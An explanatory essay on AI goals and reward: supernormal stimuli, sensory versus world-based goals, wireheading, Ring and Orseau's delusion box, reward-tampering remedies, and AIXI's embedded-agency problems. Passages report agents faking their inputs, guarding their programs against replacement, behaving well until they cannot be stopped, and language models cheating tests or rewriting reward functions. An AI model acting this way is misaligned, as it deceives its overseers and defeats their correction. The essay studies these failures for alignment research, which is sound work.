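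Animals respond more strongly to some artificial objects than to the real thing. Biologists call these objects supernormal stimuli. Tinbergen and a colleague had found that herring gull chicks responded more to an extremely long, thin beak than to a normal one, so Hailman included such a beak among his models in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* recounts that adult birds would rather sit on a gigantic cubical "egg" than on their own, although it is the wrong shape and colour.

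One likely reason is that natural selection could test the trigger only on beaks that existed. In *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot*, natural differences in the size of the spot strongly affected how hard chicks begged. If a stronger response to larger spots or longer beaks helped chicks get fed, and no parent had a beak twice the normal length, nothing stopped the response from rising beyond the natural range. A sensory score checked only on ordinary inputs has the same weakness, and an agent that searches for the highest score will tend to find the unusual inputs.

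Other species can exploit these triggers. One jellyfish has fluorescent lures that young rockfish attack vigorously, although there is nothing there for them to eat. But exaggeration doesn't always work. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that when researchers played the begging calls of cuckoo chicks to barn swallows, the parents did not feed their young more often, and the males fed them less. Biologists had thought that these calls were supernormal stimuli for the birds that raise cuckoo chicks.

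### From crude triggers to values about the world

People care about things that are much harder to detect than a red spot, such as whether a friend is cheating them. Turner thinks genes can't build a circuit to detect thoughts about such things directly. For example, Turner doubts that a circuit finds the brain's concept of a person by its usual position relative to the visual areas. The brains of people who are blind from birth develop differently, so the circuit would connect to the wrong place, and blind people would lose whatever concern for others depended on it. Turner put the chance that genes directly reach several of these more abstract thoughts at about 3%.

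A commenter replied that genes only need to specify a rough proxy, which picks out the right learned concept early on and is then replaced by it. Imprinting would be one example. Turner answered that imprinting relies on things the chick can see, and that nobody had said what the proxy for "someone is cheating me" would be. Another commenter thought that genes influence the newer parts of the brain through signals from inside the body, such as hunger or a racing heart, which older circuits already control. Turner agreed that some of this probably happens, but knew of no evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts.

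Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, and tries to solve it by letting crude triggers and learned predictions correct each other. A toddler's fear of strangers is an example. A simple circuit detects that an adult is present, whether or not the child knows them, and makes the child afraid unless the learning part of the brain predicts safety or comfort. The learning part has no such prediction about a stranger, so the child is afraid, and the learning part comes to expect fear when that person appears. If the stranger stays and plays, and nothing bad happens, other circuits signal that it is safe to relax. The next time, the child expects to have fun, and that expectation keeps the first circuit from making the child afraid.

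Byrnes suggests that emotions such as envy and guilt have an internal trigger. Watching someone take a punch in the stomach activates some of the same cells as taking one, so it produces a faint urge to cringe. The older part of the brain can detect that faint signal, which gives it a clue to what the other person is feeling. Byrnes's evidence is partly introspection and partly the lack of any other explanation that fits the rest of the theory.

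If something like this is right, a sensory trigger can lead to values that aren't about the senses. But the trigger doesn't determine what those values will be. While a gosling grows up beside its mother, her presence and the sight of her predict reward equally well, so the gosling could come to value either. In the discussion under a later essay, *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes expects learners to value noticeable things in the world that have tended to come just before a reward. A commenter thought that a smarter learner would look for something closer to the reward itself.

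Learned values may also carry over to new theories better than a goal written for a single model. Wei Dai had pointed out that people keep their everyday model alongside physics. Another participant in the discussion of Turner's essay suggested that people use many overlapping ontologies and learn to apply their values across them long before they hear about cells.

### When the sensors change

In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore lenses that turned his view upside down. He was clumsy at first, but after several days he could get about fairly well. A goal that depends only on the signal does not adapt in this way when the sensors change. Suppose a robot's builders want it to stay under open sky, so they give it the goal of keeping the upper half of its image bright. If someone then fits it with lenses like Stratton's, it can score well by turning its camera upside down, or by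 finding somewhere with a dark ceiling and a bright floor. The format of the image is unchanged, with the same number of dots and the same range of brightness.

The format of sensory input can also change. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues connected a camera to 400 vibrating points that pressed against a blind person's back. With practice, blind people could recognise objects from the vibrations. A person who wanted to find a telephone could do so through the new sense, but a utility function defined over signals from the eye would not apply to vibrations on the back.

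To carry the old goal over, someone has to convert the new signals. Let $f$ be the old sensor, $f'$ the new one and $s$ the old score. The new score $s'$ should satisfy

$$s'(f'(x))=s(f(x))\quad\text{for every world state }x$$

The old score can't be converted to work with a new sensor if that sensor can't detect a difference the score depended on. For example, a black-and-white camera can't replace a colour one if the goal is to see red. Where a conversion does exist, someone still has to find it by matching signals that have the same cause. They can do this by running both sensors side by side or by working out how each responds to the world.

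Even a perfect conversion may preserve the wrong thing. Suppose a greenhouse thermometer is meant to show "warm" at 18°C, the temperature the plants need, but it reads two degrees too high and shows "warm" at 16°C. The owner replaces it with an accurate one. Setting the new thermometer to show "warm" at 16°C would preserve the old signal, but the plants still need 18°C. The sensory goal supports only the 16°C setting, because it is defined by the signal and doesn't refer to the plants.

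### Rewards from measured signals

Some researchers want AI systems to depend more on signals like these. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI will surpass human knowledge by learning from what happens when it acts. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to get more reward, and developers often base that reward on human judgement, for example by asking an expert whether a piece of health advice looks good. Silver and Sutton object that an agent trained this way can't discover strategies the expert underrates. They propose "grounded rewards", which come from the consequences of the agent's actions. A health assistant could get its reward from the user's heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. People's reports of their own experience, such as whether a cake tasted good, also count.

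No single measurement covers everything a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose and combine the signals for each goal. The user's satisfaction would then train the network. As Byrnes interprets the proposal, the reward might look like this:

$$r_t=\sum_{i=1}^{100}w_i\,z_{i,t}$$

Each $z_i$ is a measured signal, such as the user's weight or a company's profits, and $w_i$ is the importance the network gives it. The agent learns to increase $r$, while the network adjusts each $w_i$ to increase the user's satisfaction.

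A measurement can stop tracking what mattered once an agent tries to raise it. Suppose an hour of practising old exam questions adds 6 marks to a student's Spanish result, while an hour of conversation adds 2 marks but improves their Spanish far more. A tutor rewarded for marks will always choose the exam questions. Exam results may have been a good guide to students' Spanish when teachers weren't choosing every lesson to raise their marks.

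Silver and Sutton expect feedback to correct such mistakes. If the student complains of being unable to hold a conversation, the network can give exam results less weight. They argue that if an agent were told to make paperclips, signs of human concern could likewise change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They also say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

Byrnes agrees that agents will learn mainly from experience, but thinks the plan for their goals would be disastrous. An agent that wanted only to improve a user's fitness readings would, if it could, force the user to exercise forever. Adjusting the weights doesn't help if every combination of the 100 signals leads to something similar, and Byrnes calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". Corrections work on today's agents because people can switch them off and edit them. A sufficiently capable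 agent would expect this and plan around it, perhaps by behaving well until nobody could stop it. Rewarding the agent only for the next hour's results might make it safer, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. (Sutton replied on the social network X, and Byrnes answered him there.)

To support the claim that every combination is dangerous, Byrnes gives examples rather than a proof, and he thinks a safe reward function probably exists. People are evidence for this, since some are both highly capable and kind. But the human reward system seems to depend on what a person is thinking as well as on what they sense, and nobody yet knows how it responds to thoughts.

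Silver and Sutton also count it as a safety advantage that an agent that learns from experience can notice faulty hardware and work around it. An agent rewarded for sensor readings has a reason to work around a fault that lowers its reward. But if the agent is rewarded for healthy heart-rate readings and the monitor sticks at one, it has no reason to fix the monitor.

### States defined by goals

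All these proposals treat the agent's picture of the world as separate from its goal. In lecture slides on the history of AI, Sutton describes a gradual move towards defining both in terms of experience. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, go further and derive the picture from the goal. They took the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who thought that people group different objects as "cups" because the objects serve the same purpose.

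Amir and colleagues define an experience as a sequence of observations and actions. An agent usually can't be sure which experience its behaviour will lead to, so they define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Write $A\sim_g B$ if goal $g$ ranks distributions $A$ and $B$ equally. All the distributions that are equally good form one "telic state", from the Greek word for purpose, and the full set of telic states is

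$$\mathcal{S}_g=\Delta(\mathcal{H})/\!\sim_g$$

Here $\Delta(\mathcal{H})$ is the set of all distributions over experiences, and the division sign means sorting them into groups of equals.

In their example, a person can walk to the park by any of six routes. If the person only wants to get there, all six belong to the same telic state. If the person also wants coffee, the same six routes split into two states, one for those that pass a favourite café and one for the rest, because that difference now matters.

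An agent can then learn by moving its behaviour towards a better telic state. Amir and colleagues measure how far it has to move with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used to compare models. If the person wants to pass the café on half of their walks, the divergence is 0.51 when they pass it on 10% of walks and 0.02 when they pass it on 40%.

Real agents can't detect tiny differences, so Amir and colleagues also let two distributions count as equal if their chances of success differ by no more than a small amount. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, a 50% chance counts as equal to a 54% chance, and 54% counts as equal to 58%, but 50% doesn't count as equal to 58%. The distributions then no longer sort into separate groups, so the definition needs a further rule to decide where one group ends and the next begins. Amir and colleagues don't address this problem.

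Like a sensory goal, a goal of this kind needs no translation when the agent's ontology changes. But the agent still needs a model of its environment to predict which experiences its actions will bring, and Amir and colleagues assume for simplicity that this model is fixed. The ranking also covers only what the agent does and observes. If the café switched to decaffeinated coffee and the walker never noticed, the route would stay in the same telic state, even if the walker wanted the coffee for its caffeine.

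## What does an agent do when it can change its own inputs?

An agent whose goal depends only on its inputs may do better by changing those inputs than by changing the things they report on.

Suppose the greenhouse keeper has two plans for the next hour. The first is to run the heater, which warms the plants with probability 0.9, and the display then shows the true temperature. The second is to leave the heater off and shine a lamp on the thermometer. The display will then read "warm" with probability 0.99, while the plants have only a 0.1 chance of being warm. With a score of 1 for "warm" or for warm plants, and 0 otherwise, the expected utilities are:

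| Plan | Sensory goal | World-based goal |
|---|---|---|
| Heater | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Lamp | 0.99 | 0.10 |

A keeper with the sensory goal chooses the lamp, and one with the world-based goal chooses the heater.

The sensory keeper gains only 0.09 by using the lamp, while the plants' chance of being warm falls by 0.8. The keeper has no preference for cold plants, and it could run the heater as well. But with the lamp on, the heater can add at most 0.01, so even a small fuel cost is a reason to leave the heater off.

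### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, put the lamp trick in a general form. Their delusion box sits between an agent and the world. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a small program, $d_t$, which the box runs on whatever the world sends:

$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

Here $o^e_t$ is the observation the world sends and $o_t$ is the one the agent receives. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The keeper's lamp works roughly like a program that outputs "warm" for every input.

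Ring and Orseau gave the box to four agents modelled on AIXI, which differ in what they want and how they weight the future.

The reward-seeking agent wants a high reward signal, with a maximum of 1 per step, so it programs the box to output 1. It has to be fairly sure that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability that it does, and $\bar r$ the average reward for honest work. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Honest work is worth $\bar r$ if there is a box and at most 1 if there isn't. The agent will therefore use the box once

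$$P>P\bar r+(1-P),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work yields a reward of 0.9, the threshold is 0.91, and if it yields 0.5, the threshold is 0.67. The agent may well switch earlier, because the calculation assumes the best case for honest work. Exploration can bring $P$ as close to 1 as necessary, so a higher reward for honest work only delays the switch, unless that reward is the maximum.

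The goal-seeking agent receives value once, when its observations pass a test, such as one showing that it has reached the end of a maze. Each step of delay halves that value. Suppose a sequence of three observations would pass the test, but reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps. The agent then values reaching the goal at $2^{-10}$ and using the box at $P\times2^{-3}$, where $P$ is the probability that the box produces the sequence, so it uses the box if $P$ is above 1 in 128.

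The prediction-seeking agent gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The world is complicated and causes errors, so the agent uses the box to replace its observations with monotonous ones that are easy to predict.

"Delusion" is a slightly misleading name for what the reward-seeker does, because it has to overwrite only its reward and can still observe the world accurately. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world. Ring and Orseau thought this made those two agents more like human drug users.

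### The agent that leaves the box alone

The knowledge-seeking agent starts with a huge set of weighted programs that might describe its environment, and tries to rule out as much of the weight as it can by some distant date. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the programs that still fit its history $h$.

The box is no use for this, because the agent wrote the box's program and already knows what it will output. Suppose the programs containing a delusion box have a combined weight of 1/16, and the true program has a weight of 1/1,000. An agent that always uses the box can learn that it has one, but it can never get the total weight of the programs it hasn't ruled out below 1/16. If it looks at the world instead, it can keep reducing that total towards 1/1,000.

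The knowledge-seeker is an important exception because its goal is experience-based, with a utility function that takes only its history as input, yet it doesn't lead to tampering. The other three agents can write for themselves the inputs that score highest, but the knowledge-seeker can't surprise itself with its own program.

But this exception may fail when the world isn't deterministic. Ring and Orseau's agent looks for observations it can't predict. In a deterministic world, this amounts to looking for information, but in a world with real randomness, noise distracts the agent, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, placed agents in a grid next to a tile that emitted random percepts. Agents that got utility from unpredictable observations stopped exploring and watched the tile. An agent that got utility from changes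 in its beliefs ignored the tile, because it learned nothing from noise. A delusion box containing a source of randomness would presumably also trap an agent that seeks unpredictable observations.

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeker might be the best design for a generally intelligent machine. But a knowledge-seeker in charge of a greenhouse might let the plants freeze to see what happens. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) objects that the knowledge-seeker's goal is too specialised to help people who want an agent to do something else.

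### From reward to survival

So far, nothing can harm the agents. Next, Ring and Orseau put each agent's program inside the environment, where something could overwrite it. In their simplest case, the program is either the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output a reward of 0.

A reward-seeker with a delusion box gets a reward of 1 at every step while its program is intact, and 0 once the simpleton has replaced it. An agent whose only goal is to keep its original program also scores 1 while that program is intact and 0 afterward, so the same plan is best for both agents.

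Tampering has removed every difference between outcomes except survival, which the reward-seeker never valued for its own sake. The keeper had to think about fuel, weather and frost before switching to the lamp, but now all that matters is how long the arrangement lasts. If there is a 1% chance each hour that someone will remove the lamp for good, it lasts 100 hours on average. Locking the greenhouse door could cut that risk to 0.1%, which would extend the average to 1,000 hours and add about 900 "warm" readings.

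Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems. This result covers the special case of an agent that already understands its environment, but they expected agents that have to learn about their environment to end up behaving similarly. They also thought a goal-seeker might first find somewhere safe to use the box, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

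Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) also expect a sufficiently advanced agent to take control of its reward, in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, under two assumptions the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. That outcome depends on the agent being able to win this competition, which is much harder than pointing a lamp at a thermometer.

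### True utility, inner signal and delusion

If an agent treated its reward as evidence about what its designers want, it might have no reason to fake the evidence. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to build such an agent. ("Wireheading" is the usual name for an agent's tampering with its own reward.) They separate three things that a single reward signal runs together:

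$$\check r=u^*(s),\qquad r=d_s(\check r)$$

The true utility function $u^*$ measures how good the world state $s$ is. The inner signal $\check r$ equals this utility, and the delusion function $d_s$ turns it into the reward $r$ that the agent observes. If the sensors are working, $d_s$ leaves the signal unchanged. If the agent has fixed its sensor at 1, $d_s$ returns 1 whatever the value of $\check r$.

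Treating the reward as evidence isn't enough by itself. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, an agent doesn't know whether it is supposed to win or lose at chess. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function on which losing scores −1, and 1/3 to one on which losing scores +1. A neutral position scores 0 on both. The agent can lose on purpose and fix its sensor at +1. If it then treats the signal as accurate, it will be certain that losing was the goal and will assign the result a utility of 1. Because it can foresee this, it prefers losing to the neutral position, and so chooses its evidence to support the goal that is easiest to satisfy.

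Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict which actions the agent may take. For each state $s$ that an action might lead to, the agent makes two predictions. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the sensor will report $r$, and $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the state deserves $r$, going by the agent's current beliefs about $u^*$. It may take the action only if

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every }r$$

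in every such state. Losing with a rigged sensor breaks this rule, because the sensor is certain to report +1, while the agent thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that a loss deserves it. Losing with an honest sensor is allowed, but has an expected utility of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. In a small simulation, an ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with honest sensors.

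The rule is attractive because nobody has to list all the ways of tampering in advance. But it assumes a lot. The two predictions have to agree wherever the sensors are accurate, and to arrange this, designers need some states in which they already know the sensors are accurate. The rule must permit at least one action. Sensors must fail only when the agent deliberately interferes with them, but a thermometer can give a wrong reading just because it is in the sun. The proof also covers only an agent that acts once and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences for later work.

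They also point out that some of the utility functions the agent considers might favour tampering. One is "the world is as good as my sensor reports". Like any sensory goal, it can be written as a function of world states, so writing a goal in that form doesn't by itself protect it from tampering.

Some assumptions like these are unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The robot might suspect a fault and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes could be the faulty one and the reward for showering correct. The robot can't tell which from the rewards alone.

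Without further information, a robot provably can't know whether the rewards it observes are the true ones. For any world in which each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, there is a mirror world in which the true reward is 1 minus that number and a different sensor fault produces exactly the same observations. Behaviour that earns a true reward of 8 over ten steps in the first world earns 2 in the second, and the robot has no evidence about which world it is in.

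Even if a reward signal has never been faulty, an agent can't be sure what it refers to. If people send a high reward to show that they like something, the agent may conclude that they liked the reward being sent. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation could refute this, because whenever people were pleased, they also sent the reward.

### What tampering requires

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) states that an agent has a reason to tamper only if it can and if tampering increases the reward it observes. The keeper will choose the lamp only if the keeper discovers that option, can carry it out easily enough, and cares about the signal.

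An agent can discover how to change its own inputs with very little understanding. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats, and pressing a bar sent a current to what they took to be the reward centre. The rats learned to press it by trial and error, without understanding the wiring. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogy to this experiment when the agent is a reward-seeker. An agent that plans can work out how to change its inputs before trying it. The keeper would need to be about 90% sure that the lamp would work before choosing it over a cold greenhouse and an accurate display.

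Whether the keeper gains by using the lamp depends on its surroundings. Over a day, the lamp gives the keeper 2.16 extra "warm" readings. If being caught meant losing 21.6 readings, as many as the heater produces in a day, a 10% chance of being caught would cancel the gain. Inspections can therefore deter a sensory keeper, but only until it gets better at avoiding them.

The keeper might also change the scoring rule so that "cold" scores 1. If it judges plans by the present rule, it gains nothing, because that rule still scores "cold" as 0. But if a computer in the next room calculates the score and the keeper wants to receive a high number from it, rewriting the computer's program works as well as using the lamp. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe agents that evaluate every plan by their current reward function, which removes the incentive to rewrite it. These agents would still need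 a separate remedy for the lamp.

### Does training on reward make reward the goal?

AIXI maximizes its reward signal because Hutter defined it to do so, but nobody writes a goal into a neural network this way. Training adjusts the network so that whatever led to a reward becomes more likely in similar situations. Turner argued in 2022 that this gives us no reason to assume the network will have reward as its goal.

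Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The computations that led to the reward were about rubbish, so training strengthens those. Later the robot finds out about the button. It can foresee that pressing it would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish lying around. If it has come to care about putting rubbish in the bin, that is a reason not to press. Turner adds that natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their aim in life.

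If Turner is right, a keeper trained with a reward for every "warm" reading could end up wanting "warm" readings, wanting warm plants, or just habitually switching on the heater in cold weather. All three would have earned the same reward while the display worked. Only the first would use the lamp because it produces "warm" readings.

*When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a LessWrong discussion, collects replies arguing that training can still produce an agent that pursues reward. Gwern gives the example of a machine with two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network learns to pull the left lever. If the reward moves to the right lever after training has stopped, the network keeps pulling left forever, so it never had reward as its goal. But a network that also receives a record of its past rewards switches to the right lever after perhaps five failures, with no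 further training. This network works out where the reward is, even though the method that trained it does no planning.

This shows that the training method doesn't settle the question. Finding the lever that gives reward is also what the second network was trained to do, so its doing so doesn't show that it would tamper with its record of rewards. Another participant thinks people pursue reward rather badly and expects better planners to pursue it more accurately. On this account, people refuse the experience machine partly because the thought of abandoning their families is so vivid that it outweighs all the pleasure they would get.

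In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner concedes that language models are trained on text about rewards before reward training begins. Thoughts like "this will score well" may therefore already occur in them, and reward training could strengthen those thoughts. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect it to emerge spontaneously from ordinary training.

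The evidence on trained systems is mixed. Language models often cheat on tests, such as by writing the expected answers into a program, but Turner says that they are finding an unintended solution, not pursuing the reward signal itself. Direct tampering is rare. The AI company Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit, and the models rewrote their own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts this as only a weak positive signal because the training was so artificial. When tampering is easy, models learn it quickly. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) let small models grade their own summaries and used the grades as rewards. Rewards rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. But the models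 might only have learned to give high grades, which would fit Turner's account.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested motives more directly. They trained copies of an OpenAI model on invented documents to make some believe that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task and others that it rewarded honesty. Late in the model's training, before any safety training, copies trained to believe the grader rewarded finishing the task broke an explicit promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for those trained to believe it rewarded honesty. Earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. This is good evidence that training can make a model care more about what its grader rewards, but not that the model would rig the signal if it could. The model may also seek the grader's approval only as a means to something else.

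### Whose failure is it?

The keeper with the lamp hasn't made a mistake, because the keeper knows that the plants are probably cold, correctly expects a "warm" reading, and gets one. Ring and Orseau make the same point about their agents: "From the agent's perspective, it is just doing its job". The designer made the mistake by specifying "warm" readings when the goal was warm plants.

Changing its own inputs would be a failure by the agent's own standard if the agent wanted something other than the inputs themselves. A greenhouse keeper who wants warm plants doesn't warm them by shining a lamp on the thermometer, and the false reading makes it harder to know when to turn on the heater. Hibbard therefore proposed defining utility over the agent's model of the world, so that a faked reading adds no utility.

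People who value only how their lives feel are like the sensory keeper, except that changing a signal helps them only if it changes the feeling. They have no reason to object to the experience machine, or to a drug that made every hour more pleasant and did no later harm, though they can still object to most real drugs. Olds and Milner's rats pressed the bar so eagerly that they neglected food and sleep. Suppose the current felt like +10 an hour and killed a rat after 72 hours, while an ordinary life offered 10,000 waking hours at +1. The totals are 720 and 10,000, so the rat would have chosen badly even if it cared only about pleasure. A better planner would have arranged for food first, much as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker protects its program.

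These figures also assume that the current felt good. The experiment showed only that the current made the rats press the bar again, not how it felt.

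## How does an agent that is part of the world find its own experience?

A sensory goal doesn't require a theory of plants, and it doesn't seem to require a theory of the agent's own mind either. The percept "warm" scores 1 as soon as it arrives, even if the agent doesn't know it has a thermometer, a memory or a body. In AIXI, for example, Hutter's definition fixes what counts as a percept, so the agent never has to find its own input channel. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, AIXI treats the environment as if it had a slot for the agent.

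A computer in a greenhouse is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world it models, made of the same kinds of parts as its surroundings. Frost can damage it, and its owner can rewire it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, so it must work out for itself which events in the world are its percepts.

### What the agent has to work out

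Suppose the greenhouse keeper is now a program running on that computer. A thermometer in the plant bed sends a signal down a cable to a register, a small piece of memory, and the program reads the register. To plan ahead, the keeper has to:

1. Describe a possible course of the world in physical terms, including the computer. The description contains atoms and voltages, but no label that marks any of them as "my percept".
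2. Guess which of these physical events are its percepts. It might guess that a positive voltage in a certain register is "warm". Call this guess $b$, so that a world state $x_t$ produces the percept $b(x_t)$.
3. Compare the results with its percepts so far, and become more confident in the combinations of world and guess that fit.
4. Use those combinations to predict the percepts that each act would bring, and score them.

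The expected utility of an act $a$ is then

$$EU_{\text{sense}}(a)=\sum_{x,\,b}P(x,b\mid a)\sum_{t=1}^{m}s\big(b(x_t)\big)$$

where $x$ is a whole course of states, $x_1$ to $x_m$. The guess $b$ does the same job as the perceptual filter $f$, which turns world states into percepts. Someone describing the greenhouse from outside can simply write down $f$, but the keeper has to infer it. The fixed format of its input doesn't help, because a list containing only "warm" and "cold" doesn't show which voltage is which.

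### Bridge hypotheses

A guess like $b$ is a bridge hypothesis, a belief about which physical events correspond to the agent's own percepts or experiences. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013) illustrates this with an imaginary agent called Cai, who sees four patches of colour at a time, each cyan, magenta or yellow. Cai believes the world is a cellular automaton, a grid of nine white, black or grey tiles that change according to fixed rules. It believes it is the black tile in the centre. Only the four tiles that share an edge with Cai can affect it directly, so it guesses that the patches show its neighbours to the south, west, north and east.

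Two hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen so far:

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan |
| Physics | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but white and black tiles sometimes change when they are between two others | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else changes |

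Hypothesis A has the simpler bridge, and B has the simpler physics. They predict different colours in future, so they differ in more than wording. Suppose Cai weights hypotheses by length, as AIXI does, halving the weight for each extra bit. If A takes 30 bits for its physics and 8 for its bridge, and B takes 20 and 13, then B is 5 bits shorter and gets 32 times the weight.

Bensinger warned against leaving complexity in either part unpenalized, but he didn't say how to balance the two. If complicated bridges carry no penalty, Cai could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complex experience. If only the simplest bridges are allowed, Cai will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own mental states.

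Bridge hypotheses also cover the agent's own hardware. An AI that examined itself under a microscope might find transistors with positive and negative voltages, but it would still have to learn which voltage corresponded to the 1 it knew from introspection. People had to make similar discoveries about the brain, which Aristotle thought was an organ for cooling the blood.

Demski and Garrabrant wonder whether an agent should have to imagine each possible world as if from outside and then find itself there, which isn't how we imagine babies learning.

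### AIXI's fixed rule and preference solipsism

AIXI uses one rule in place of all these guesses. Its next percept is the next output of whichever program is the environment. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, calls this a completely rigid bridge rule. If a program outputs "4", AIXI expects to sense "4". It can't consider the possibility that sensing "4" might instead be a certain pattern of bits somewhere inside the simulated world.

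AIXI can learn slightly more than this suggests. A program that simulates a greenhouse and outputs AIXI's percepts must contain code that finds the thermometer in the simulation and reads it. That code adds to the program's length, so AIXI does weigh different ideas about where its percepts come from. But it can't consider that a computer in the simulated greenhouse might be doing its thinking. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain that AIXI assumes nothing in the environment can alter its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. For example, it could learn that a magnet damages the computer's memory chips and still expect to remember everything.

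Bensinger also accuses AIXI of "preference solipsism", meaning that it cares about the world only as a source of inputs. AIXI isn't a solipsist about facts, since its programs may describe a world full of people.

The charge is correct, and it applies to any agent that maximises a score of its own percepts. Better bridge hypotheses wouldn't change this, because an embedded agent could know exactly which register it reads and still care about nothing else. A programmer could also keep AIXI's rigid rule but give the agent a goal about what happens inside the programs it considers, if someone could find the right things in those programs. Preference solipsism is therefore a property of an agent's goal, separate from the missing bridge hypotheses, which are a fault in its beliefs.

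### Can AIXI foresee its own death?

Bensinger's best-known example is an AIXI robot that drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. The robot doesn't predict its own death, and might predict that it will go on seeing the laboratory, or see better with the camera lens out of the way. Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue in which a fictional defender of AIXI proposes one repair after another.

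Several of the repairs use rewards, such as punishing the robot whenever it lifts an anvil or goes near a cliff, or giving it a long training period with hardware changes that are only just safe. Bensinger replies that this teaches the robot what its programmers consider deadly, which may differ from what is deadly. A robot that rescues climbers has to go near cliffs, and it can't learn from a fall that destroys it. The robot may also notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and experiment when nobody is there. These are good objections to relying on punishment alone, but punishment could still prevent many ordinary accidents.

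Bensinger is right that neither of the next two repairs works. The defender then suggests that AIXI already has something like a death, because it ignores rewards after its last cycle. But a programmer sets the last cycle in advance, and an anvil could destroy the robot before then. The other repair is to delete every program in which rewards continue after signs of imminent death, but that would require a list of everything a camera might show just before the robot died.

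A stranger proposal is to start the robot in a simulated hell, so that it believes it will return there if its body breaks and fears this. Bensinger answers that the robot will either test this belief and lose its fear, or be too afraid to test it and let the false belief distort its other ideas. The second outcome is harder to assess because nobody knows how far the distortion would spread.

The most promising repair is to add either a special symbol for death, which can be followed only by itself, or programs that halt. Bensinger replies that AIXI would give these programs too little weight. A program that produces all the robot's percepts so far and then stops needs an extra instruction that a program that keeps going doesn't need, however long the robot has lived. He compares predicting death to seeing the numbers 6, 4, 2 and predicting that "PINEAPPLE" comes next.

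In fact, AIXI as usually defined already includes programs that stop producing percepts, as Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out. Write $\xi(e\mid h,a)$ for the probability that AIXI gives to percept $e$ after history $h$ and action $a$. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that no percept will come:

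$$P(\text{death}\mid h,a)=1-\sum_e \xi(e\mid h,a)$$

AIXI can therefore represent an end to its percepts without a special symbol. Bensinger's point about weight is stronger, but a small probability of death can still matter. Suppose a program that stops after the anvil falls is 10 bits longer than one that continues. If these are the only two programs, AIXI gives death a probability of 1 in 1,025. If the robot expects 10,000 more hours at an average reward of 0.9 per hour, that risk lowers its expected total reward by about 9 units. It will drop the anvil only if it expects to gain more than that by doing so.

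Surviving makes AIXI more confident that it is safe. Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that its greenhouse is safe or that it carries a 10% risk of death every hour. It then estimates a 5% risk of dying in the next hour. If it survives a day, that estimate falls to about 0.7%, even if the greenhouse is the dangerous one. But surviving a day without touching the anvil is no evidence about what the anvil would do. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI can go on expecting death from actions it never takes, so it may come to believe that it will live forever while still believing that it can be killed.

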